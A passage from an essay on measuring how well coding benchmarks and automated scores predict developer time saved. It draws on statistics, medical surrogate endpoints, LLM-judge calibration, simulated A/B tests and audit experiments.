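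Schultzberg corrects for noise by estimating its variance in each measurement and subtracting it before calculating the correlation. In the example, the observed variance of the outcome is 0.18, and subtracting the noise variance of 0.09 leaves the true variance of 0.09. This removes the bias on average, provided the errors in the score and the outcome are unrelated, but it doesn't make the data more informative. The example assumes 200 past product changes, but with ten models, the subtraction can easily leave a variance below zero or a correlation above 1.

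A benchmark can also seem to predict utility better than another only because it has more problems, which makes its scores less noisy. For example, two benchmarks might each correlate 0.8 with utility if they had unlimited problems, but one has 66 and the other 500. If the models' true scores on both have a standard deviation of 10 points around an average of 50%, and errors are independent, the smaller benchmark has a reliability of about 0.73 and the larger one 0.95. Their correlations with utility then fall to about 0.68 and 0.78, before any noise from the developers.

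Running more problems costs far less than recruiting more developers. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) calculated automated scores from all 11,490 available texts instead of only the 100 that people had rated. This narrowed the confidence intervals for the correlations by 16% on one dataset and 51% on another, with no extra human ratings. Researchers comparing coding benchmarks should likewise run every problem several times, then spend the rest of the budget on developers.

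### Models or outcomes that are too alike

A larger study does not help much if the outcome has little room to improve, as with Hua's merge rates. More pull requests would give a more precise estimate of the small remaining difference, but they could not show how much larger the difference would be if merge rates had more room to rise.

A related problem is that benchmark scores correlate less with utility when the models studied have similar scores, an effect called restriction of range. For example, a score might correlate 0.8 with utility across models whose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. If the study included only models from the top of the market, whose scores have a standard deviation of 5, the differences in score would explain less of the variation in utility. The correlation would fall to 0.32, assuming that each point still brought the same average benefit and that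 the other influences on utility were as large as before.

Deutsch and colleagues (2022) found that automatic scores for summarisation systems agreed much less with human rankings when the systems' scores were close. BERTScore's agreement with human rankings, measured by Kendall's τ, was 0.77 over all pairs of systems on one dataset but 0.42 over the 20% of pairs with the closest scores. For ROUGE, an older score that counts words and phrases shared with a reference summary, τ was 0.08 on one dataset and 0.0 on the other for pairs less than half a point apart, little or no better than guessing. Half a point was also the average improvement that researchers reported for new systems.

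Other automated tests show the same pattern. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) looked for benchmarks that predict which language model is the best starting point for a reward model, which is trained to rate other models' answers. Some benchmarks correlated at 0.8 or more with the final results but were of limited use for choosing among the top models. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that a shortened benchmark agrees with the full version more often when the models are further apart in performance.

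Human measurements also get harder when systems are close in quality. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) calculated the chance that human evaluators would find a significant difference between two summarisation systems in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*. For systems one to two ROUGE points apart, that chance was about 20% with 100 texts and 50% with 500.

A study can avoid restricted range by including some very weak models, but this can make a benchmark look more useful to buyers than it is, because they already know that a current model beats one from 2023. A single extreme model can also determine which score appears better. In one of Graham and Baldwin's examples, two translation scores ranked the systems equally well, with rank correlations of 0.965. Their ordinary correlations differed, at 0.88 and 0.97, mainly because of the one system that people had rated worst.

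The models in a study should therefore cover the range that buyers consider. Researchers should report the slope, because testing a narrower range of models doesn't change it on average, and repeat the analysis without the weakest model. They can also assign more developers to comparisons between models that are close in quality, where a benchmark is most likely to be wrong. Deutsch and colleagues recommend something similar for summaries, with people directly comparing systems of similar quality.

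### When newer models are better at everything

Newer models tend to score higher on most benchmarks and may also help developers more. If they do, almost any benchmark will correlate with usefulness across several years of models, even one that can't help anyone choose between two models released in the same month. The invented figures below show an extreme case.

| Model | Issue-resolution score | Function-writing score | Minutes saved per task |
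|---|---|---|---|
| Older A | 30 | 40 | 2 |
| Older B | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| Older C | 40 | 30 | 6 |
| Newer D | 60 | 70 | 12 |
| Newer E | 65 | 65 | 14 |
| Newer F | 70 | 60 | 16 |

Across all six models, the issue-resolution score correlates almost perfectly with time saved. The function-writing score also correlates strongly, at 0.84, even though within each generation it ranks the models in exactly the reverse order of time saved. Adding more generations with the same pattern would make this misleading correlation look more certain.

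Desai and colleagues found this overlap in real benchmarks. Model rankings on benchmarks meant to test different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as strongly as rankings on benchmarks meant to test the same ability. They excluded multi-turn tasks, so their results don't cover coding agents, but a general advantage could easily affect those too.

Benchmarks can also agree because they share a scoring method. In Desai and colleagues' data, whether two benchmarks both used an LLM judge was a better predictor of how similar their rankings were than whether they were meant to measure the same thing. This is another reason to compare evaluation tasks under a single scoring method.

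The most direct remedy is to compare models of the same generation that have different strengths. A study that needs several generations can subtract each generation's average from the scores and the utility before calculating the correlations. In the table, this would give the issue-resolution score a correlation of 1 and the function-writing score a correlation of −1. Each average uses up some of the data, so thirteen models from four generations provide about as much information as ten from a single generation.

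Desai and colleagues suggest a more general adjustment for future work: removing the first principal component. This is the weighted combination of all the benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, and it roughly represents general ability. Researchers would subtract the part of each score that this combination predicts, then test whether the remainder still relates to utility. A simpler check is to treat release date as another score. If it predicts utility as well as a benchmark does, the benchmark has added little.

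Which adjustment is right depends on the purpose. If a model's general ability makes developers faster, a benchmark that measures it is a valid predictor, and a team deciding whether to replace a two-year-old model can rely on it. But a team choosing between two new models with similar overall scores needs to know what each evaluation task adds beyond general ability. Removing the effect of general ability also leaves smaller differences between the models, so the range is restricted again and the study needs more models.

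### Making the numbers affordable

The cheapest way to reduce the number of developers is to have each one use more than one model, which removes much of the noise from differences in skill. For two models, the requirement becomes

people needed in total = 286 × (1 − correlation between a person's times with the two models)

If each developer completed two sessions and the results had a correlation of 0.5 between sessions, 143 people could detect a 10% difference, compared with a total of 572 in two separate arms. The precautions about order and practice would apply. In a study of many models, each developer could try just two or three, in combinations that link every model to the others.

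If switching models would be too disruptive, developers can first complete a few tasks with one shared model. Researchers can then use their completion times to adjust for skill. If these times correlate 0.7 with the later ones, the adjustment roughly halves the number of developers needed.

Giving each developer more tasks also helps, up to a point. It averages out the luck of getting an easy or hard task, but lasting differences between developers remain unless researchers adjust for them.

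Finding enough models is harder. Thirty-five is far more than a team would normally consider at once, and models of one generation from a handful of companies may be too similar to count separately. Older models could make up the number but would bring back the problem of general progress. A very large company could manage the number of developers. If Google divided the 29,000 developers from its experiment among 35 models, each model would have more than 800.

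Smaller organisations could pool their studies. If five companies each tested four models, one of which was common to all five, they would cover 16 models together. Each company would compare its other three models with the shared one, so that having unusually fast developers or easy tasks would not make its models look better. A chance error in a company's result for the shared model would distort all three comparisons, so each company should assign more developers to that model than to each of the others.

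Pooling data works only if the companies agree in advance on the outcome, the rule for measuring it and the versions of the benchmarks. A benchmark score may also predict time saved well at one company and badly at another, which would be visible only if several companies took part. The companies would need to start at the same time or choose a shared model that will remain available. The service that supplied Mozannar and colleagues with the autocomplete versions of CodeLlama has stopped offering them, so a new study could not easily add to those results.

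## Can a validated automated score replace further experiments?

Few companies would repeat a large pooled study for every new batch of models. The study would be much more useful if they could run the experiments once, learn how changes in a benchmark score relate to changes in developers' time, and then rely on the score. This is the strongest case for automated scores, because the benchmark is tested before anyone relies on it. Medical researchers have tried the same approach, with mixed results.

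### Surrogates in medicine

A surrogate is a measure that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about because it is cheaper or faster to obtain. In early HER2-positive breast cancer, for example, it takes about 13 years for 20% of patients to die, but about six for 20% to die or have a recurrence. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) reports that in eight trials, a treatment's effect on survival without recurrence predicted its effect on overall survival well (R² = 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.00). Later trials of similar drugs can therefore finish years sooner.

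Another marker is having no detectable tumour left after drug treatment before surgery. In 12 trials with nearly 12,000 patients, those with no detectable tumour had less than half the risk of a later event such as a relapse. But drugs that produced more of these responses did not reliably prevent more relapses. Across the trials, R² was only 0.03 (0 to 0.25).

Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why a marker can predict survival across patients but fail to predict a treatment's effect. Patients with milder disease may do well on both the marker and survival, whichever drug they take. A drug may also affect survival in ways that bypass the marker, for instance by being toxic. Finally, doctors respond to the marker. If they give stronger treatment to patients whose tumours remain, those patients may survive as long as the others.

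Similar things could happen in programming. On easy tasks, the code passes its tests and developers finish quickly, whichever model they use. A model might save time by explaining a project well, which a test of its code would not measure. And a developer who sees a failed test may review the code more carefully, so a weaker model's code could end up just as good.

Relying on an unproven surrogate can do serious harm. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* describes a trial of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Doctors hoped the drugs would prevent deaths after a heart attack, but the trial stopped early because patients on them were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on placebo.

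### Why one study can't validate a score

Schultzberg proved that validity within a study and validity across studies are independent. The invented example below illustrates this with numbers. In each study, a new model affects developers' time only through the number of passing changes it produces.

| Study | Extra passing changes per week | Hours saved per extra change | Hours saved per week |
|---|---|---|---|
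| 1 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 4 | 2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Someone who knows only that the next model will produce two extra changes can't tell whether it will save an hour or cost one.

Luck alone can produce the reverse case. Suppose every new model raises passing code and finished work by equal amounts, but luck affects each separately. Across studies, the gain in passing code predicts the gain in finished work exactly. But if two developers in the same study have the same amount of passing code, the one with the better model probably had worse luck with the tests and will tend to finish more work. Passing code therefore doesn't fully explain the model's effect.

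Since one big experiment can't validate a benchmark, three recent methods try to make an automated score trustworthy in other ways.

### Calibrating a judge on known outcomes

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, start from a cheap LLM judge and correct its scores with a small sample of known outcomes. Their recommended version works as follows:

1. The judge scores every answer from every system under comparison.
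2. Researchers obtain the outcome they really care about for a small share of one system's answers, such as 5%.
3. They fit a curve that converts a judge's score into an expected outcome. The curve can also correct for judges' bias towards long answers.
4. They apply the curve to all the answers and average the results for each system.
5. For each new system, they obtain another 50 to 200 known outcomes and check whether the converted scores are right on average. If not, they refit the curve or decline to estimate that system's quality.

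The method rests on the last term of this equation being zero for the new system:

true average = average converted score + average error of the converted scores

Landesberg and Narayan call this assumption "transport" because the curve has to carry over from one system to another. It can fail even if both systems answer the same questions, since one may write in a style that the judge overrates.

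The main test used 4,961 chat prompts and five systems. The raw judge scores put 91% of pairs of systems in the right order, and calibration raised this to 94%. Calibration improved the estimates of each system's quality more. The raw scores' 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. However, because the "known outcomes" were ratings by GPT-5, the test shows that a cheap judge can stand in for an expensive one, but not that either can predict how much a system helps people.

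A smaller test on MBPP programming problems used a better outcome, whether the code passed unit tests. GPT-4o mini was the judge, and Landesberg and Narayan fitted the curve to answers from GPT-4o. The calibration carried over to GPT-4o with two other prompts, but those versions passed almost as many tests as the original. It failed for a deliberately buggy system and for GPT-4o mini, which was judging its own answers. GPT-4o mini passed 80.9% of the tests, but its converted scores were about 6.5 points too high, which would have put it at about 87.4%, level with GPT-4o. Without the check in step 5, which caught the error, a team would have seen no difference between the two models.

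To use this method for developer utility, a company would need outcomes measured in hours of human time, so step 5 would require a small experiment with every new model. If times varied as much as they did in RealHumanEval, even an experiment with 200 developers doing one task each would have a margin of error of about 6% either way. Calibration could reduce the margin if the scores explained much of the variation, but the company would still need to run the experiments.

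### Simulating the participants

Another way to run fewer experiments with people is to have an LLM simulate the participants. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) sets out when this could work. An A/B test randomly gives each user one of two versions of a product. In the paper's method, researchers first run an A/B test with people, then prompt an LLM with each participant's characteristics and version, and learn how the simulated responses relate to the human ones. For a new product change, they simulate responses to both versions, use that relationship to convert them into predicted human outcomes, and subtract one average from the other.

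Replacing further experiments with an automated score requires two assumptions, surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy means that once researchers know a participant's characteristics and simulated response, also knowing which version the participant saw would not help them predict the outcome. Comparability means that the relationship between simulated and human responses stays the same for the new change. Researchers can test surrogacy on past experiments by checking whether the predictions are right on average for each version, but a method that passes this test can still fail on a new change.

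Persson and colleagues tried the method on data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article. In 417 tests that compared a headline phrased as a question with one that wasn't, the question lowered the share of readers who clicked by 0.116 percentage points. Simulated readers showed an effect in the same direction but only 39% as large. The best calibration raised this to about two thirds, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. This is encouraging for a fairly small model, but the test covered only one kind of change, for which human results already existed.

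Simulating a developer is much harder than simulating a click. It would require reproducing the mistakes people make with good answers. Such mistakes apparently led Merali's consultants to hand in worse work than the strongest models produced alone. An LLM playing the developer might simply accept a good answer. Persson and colleagues recommend a small pilot with people, and a larger one when the change is more novel or a wrong decision would do more harm. They conclude that results from simulated participants are correct only by assumption, and that the assumptions are hardest to justify for truly new changes.

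### When to ship, drop or test

Schultzberg's rule doesn't require a score to be reliable for every decision. It uses past experiments to decide which changes are safe to release on the score alone:

1. Define a class of similar changes, such as replacing one model with another.
2. For each past change in the class, collect the difference in score and the difference in outcome from an A/B test, along with the uncertainty in each.
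3. Remove the measurement noise, and estimate how the true differences in score and outcome vary together.
4. Measure the new change's difference in score, and calculate the risk that its real effect has the wrong sign.
5. Ship the change if the risk that it does no good is at most 10%, say. Drop it if the chance that it helps is at most 10%. Otherwise, run an A/B test.

If the true differences follow a normal distribution, and x is the new change's measured difference in score, then

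predicted outcome m = average past outcome + slope × (x − average past score difference)

risk that the change does no good = Φ(−m ÷ s)

Here s is the standard deviation of the outcome around its prediction, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. Schultzberg's running example is a customer support agent, and the outcome is the percentage of problems it resolves. The average past change raised the score by 0.5 points and the outcome by 0.05 points, the slope is 0.093, and s is 0.216. A change that raises the score by 2 points has a predicted benefit of 0.19 points and about a 19% risk of not improving the outcome, so the company should test it. A change that raises the score by 4 points has a risk of about 4%, so the company can ship it.

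The table shows how many experiments the rule would save in this example with a 10% limit on risk.

| R² between true differences in score and outcome | Shipped | Dropped | Sent to an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3% | Under 1% | 97% |
| 0.6 | 14% | 6% | 81% |
| 0.9 | 27% | 16% | 57% |

Even with an excellent automated score, a company would still test more than half of its changes in experiments, because most changes have small effects and a small difference in score is weak evidence of whether a change actually helps or hurts.

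These figures also apply only if the company knows the true relationship. Schultzberg simulated companies that had to estimate it from past changes and aimed for at most 5% harmful releases. With 100 past changes, a fifth of the companies ended up with a rule that exceeded this limit. With 400 past changes, 6% did.

### What happened with the Upworthy headlines

Schultzberg applied the rule to 183 headline changes from the Upworthy archive. GPT-4o mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked. Both measurements were fairly precise, but R² was only 0.023 after correction for noise. The rule required a 134-point improvement to ship a headline, but the scale only goes up to 100, so the rule sent all 183 changes to an A/B test.

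The data concerned headlines rather than coding, and a clear headline isn't necessarily one that people click on. Schultzberg chose this mismatch partly to show that a precise score can still be a poor predictor. The result is therefore good evidence that the rule prevents reliance on a useless score, but no evidence that coding benchmarks are useless.

Scores have done better elsewhere. *A/B Agent* (2026) compared an LLM's ratings of proposed product strategies with the results of online A/B tests and found a correlation of 0.67. If one strategy improved the main outcome and another did not, the LLM would rate the first higher about 87% of the time. A score this good could be valuable, though the study again concerned a different kind of work.

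High accuracy alone can be misleading. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) points out that published collections of A/B tests consist mostly of successes, so a judge that always prefers the new version of a web page is right about 75–85% of the time. Comparing a coding benchmark with model release date as a predictor of usefulness guards against the same mistake.

### When an old relationship stops working

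All three methods assume that what researchers learned from old systems still holds for new ones. A similar assumption failed for drugs treating advanced colorectal cancer. When patients had few other treatments, a drug's effect on the time before the disease got worse predicted its effect on survival almost perfectly (R² = 0.98 in ten trials). A later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of only 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the link weakened because more patients could get effective treatment after their disease progressed.

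A new model could weaken the link between a coding benchmark and developers' time in the same way. A company might have measured that link when developers had to repair the code themselves whenever a test failed. If a new agent repairs most failures without help, a higher first-attempt score may save much less time than it used to. *Surrogate endpoints* made the related point in 1993 that a marker suited to one class of cancer drugs may not suit another class that works differently.

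Mixing different kinds of change, such as model replacements and prompt edits, can create a misleading correlation, just as mixing old and new models can. Schultzberg gives an example in which R² is zero within each of two classes but 0.81 when they are combined.

Optimising for a score can also stop it from predicting usefulness. A team might keep editing its agent's instructions until it passes the benchmark threshold for release, and a vendor might train a model on problems that resemble the benchmark. Both can raise the score without helping developers, so the largest gains may be the least reliable evidence of usefulness.

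Under Schultzberg's rule, a company runs no experiments on the changes with the largest gains in score, so it never learns whether they helped users. In one of his simulations, gains in score beyond a certain point suddenly began to reduce the benefit to users. The company kept shipping about 19 changes per period, and 31% of them were harmful, although the rule was supposed to limit that share to 10%. Checks on the changes that still went to A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs.

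The remedy is to run audit experiments on a random sample of the changes that would otherwise ship untested under the rule. When the simulated company audited 40% of these changes, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically within three or four periods. The sample has to be random because a team that audits only the changes it doubts will learn little about the ones it trusts. An audit needn't delay a release, since most users can get the new version while a small random group keeps the old one.

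### What a coding team could learn from its own experiments

A team that has to choose between a terminal benchmark and an issue-resolution benchmark could record both scores for each new model it considers. Each time, it could also run a small randomised experiment that compares total human time with the old and new models. It should prioritise models for which the two benchmarks give conflicting results.

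The team would have trouble collecting enough experiments to apply Schultzberg's rule to model upgrades. The eight Claude upgrades that Hua counted came within about eight months. At that rate, testing 100 upgrades would take more than eight years, and the early results would be of little use in judging the latest model. The rule is much more practical for changes that a team makes every week, such as edits to an agent's instructions or to the files it reads. But those results would not validate either benchmark for choosing models, because they come from a different kind of change.

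The team should also test some changes that score badly. If it tests only those with good scores, the usual correction for noise can overstate how well the score predicts the outcome. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the estimated R² was 1 when the true value was 0.6. Measuring the score and the outcome on the same work can also make the score look like a better predictor than it is, because an unusually easy week would improve both. The benchmark should therefore use different tasks from the live experiment.

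Live experiments have another complication, which is that developers adapt to the model they get. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, gives an example with two chat models that help people write emails. Both succeed on 90% of routine requests, but the better one succeeds on 70% of difficult requests and the other on only 30%. Users of the better model are more impressed by its first answer, so most of them try something difficult next. In this second round, its success rate is 72.2%, compared with 83.3% for the worse model. The difference has two parts:

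−11.1 points = +4.4 (better answers to the worse model's mix of requests) − 15.6 (a harder mix of requests)

A coding team that compared merge rates could make the same mistake if developers gave the better model harder issues. Both benchmarks might then seem to have ranked the models incorrectly. The team can avoid this by listing the tasks before assigning models to them, or by recording each task's kind and difficulty to separate the effect of the model from that of the tasks. Li also notes that users may have learned from an old model not to attempt certain requests, so a short experiment can miss what a new model makes possible.

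After a few years, the team might have run a dozen experiments with different models. That is too few to justify replacing experiments with a benchmark, but it may be enough to identify a benchmark that often favors the less useful model. Meanwhile, the team could use the better benchmark to decide which models to test. When it adopts a model on the score alone, it could keep using the old model for a randomly chosen tenth of tasks for a month. Comparing the two models' results would check that decision and add another experiment to the team's records.
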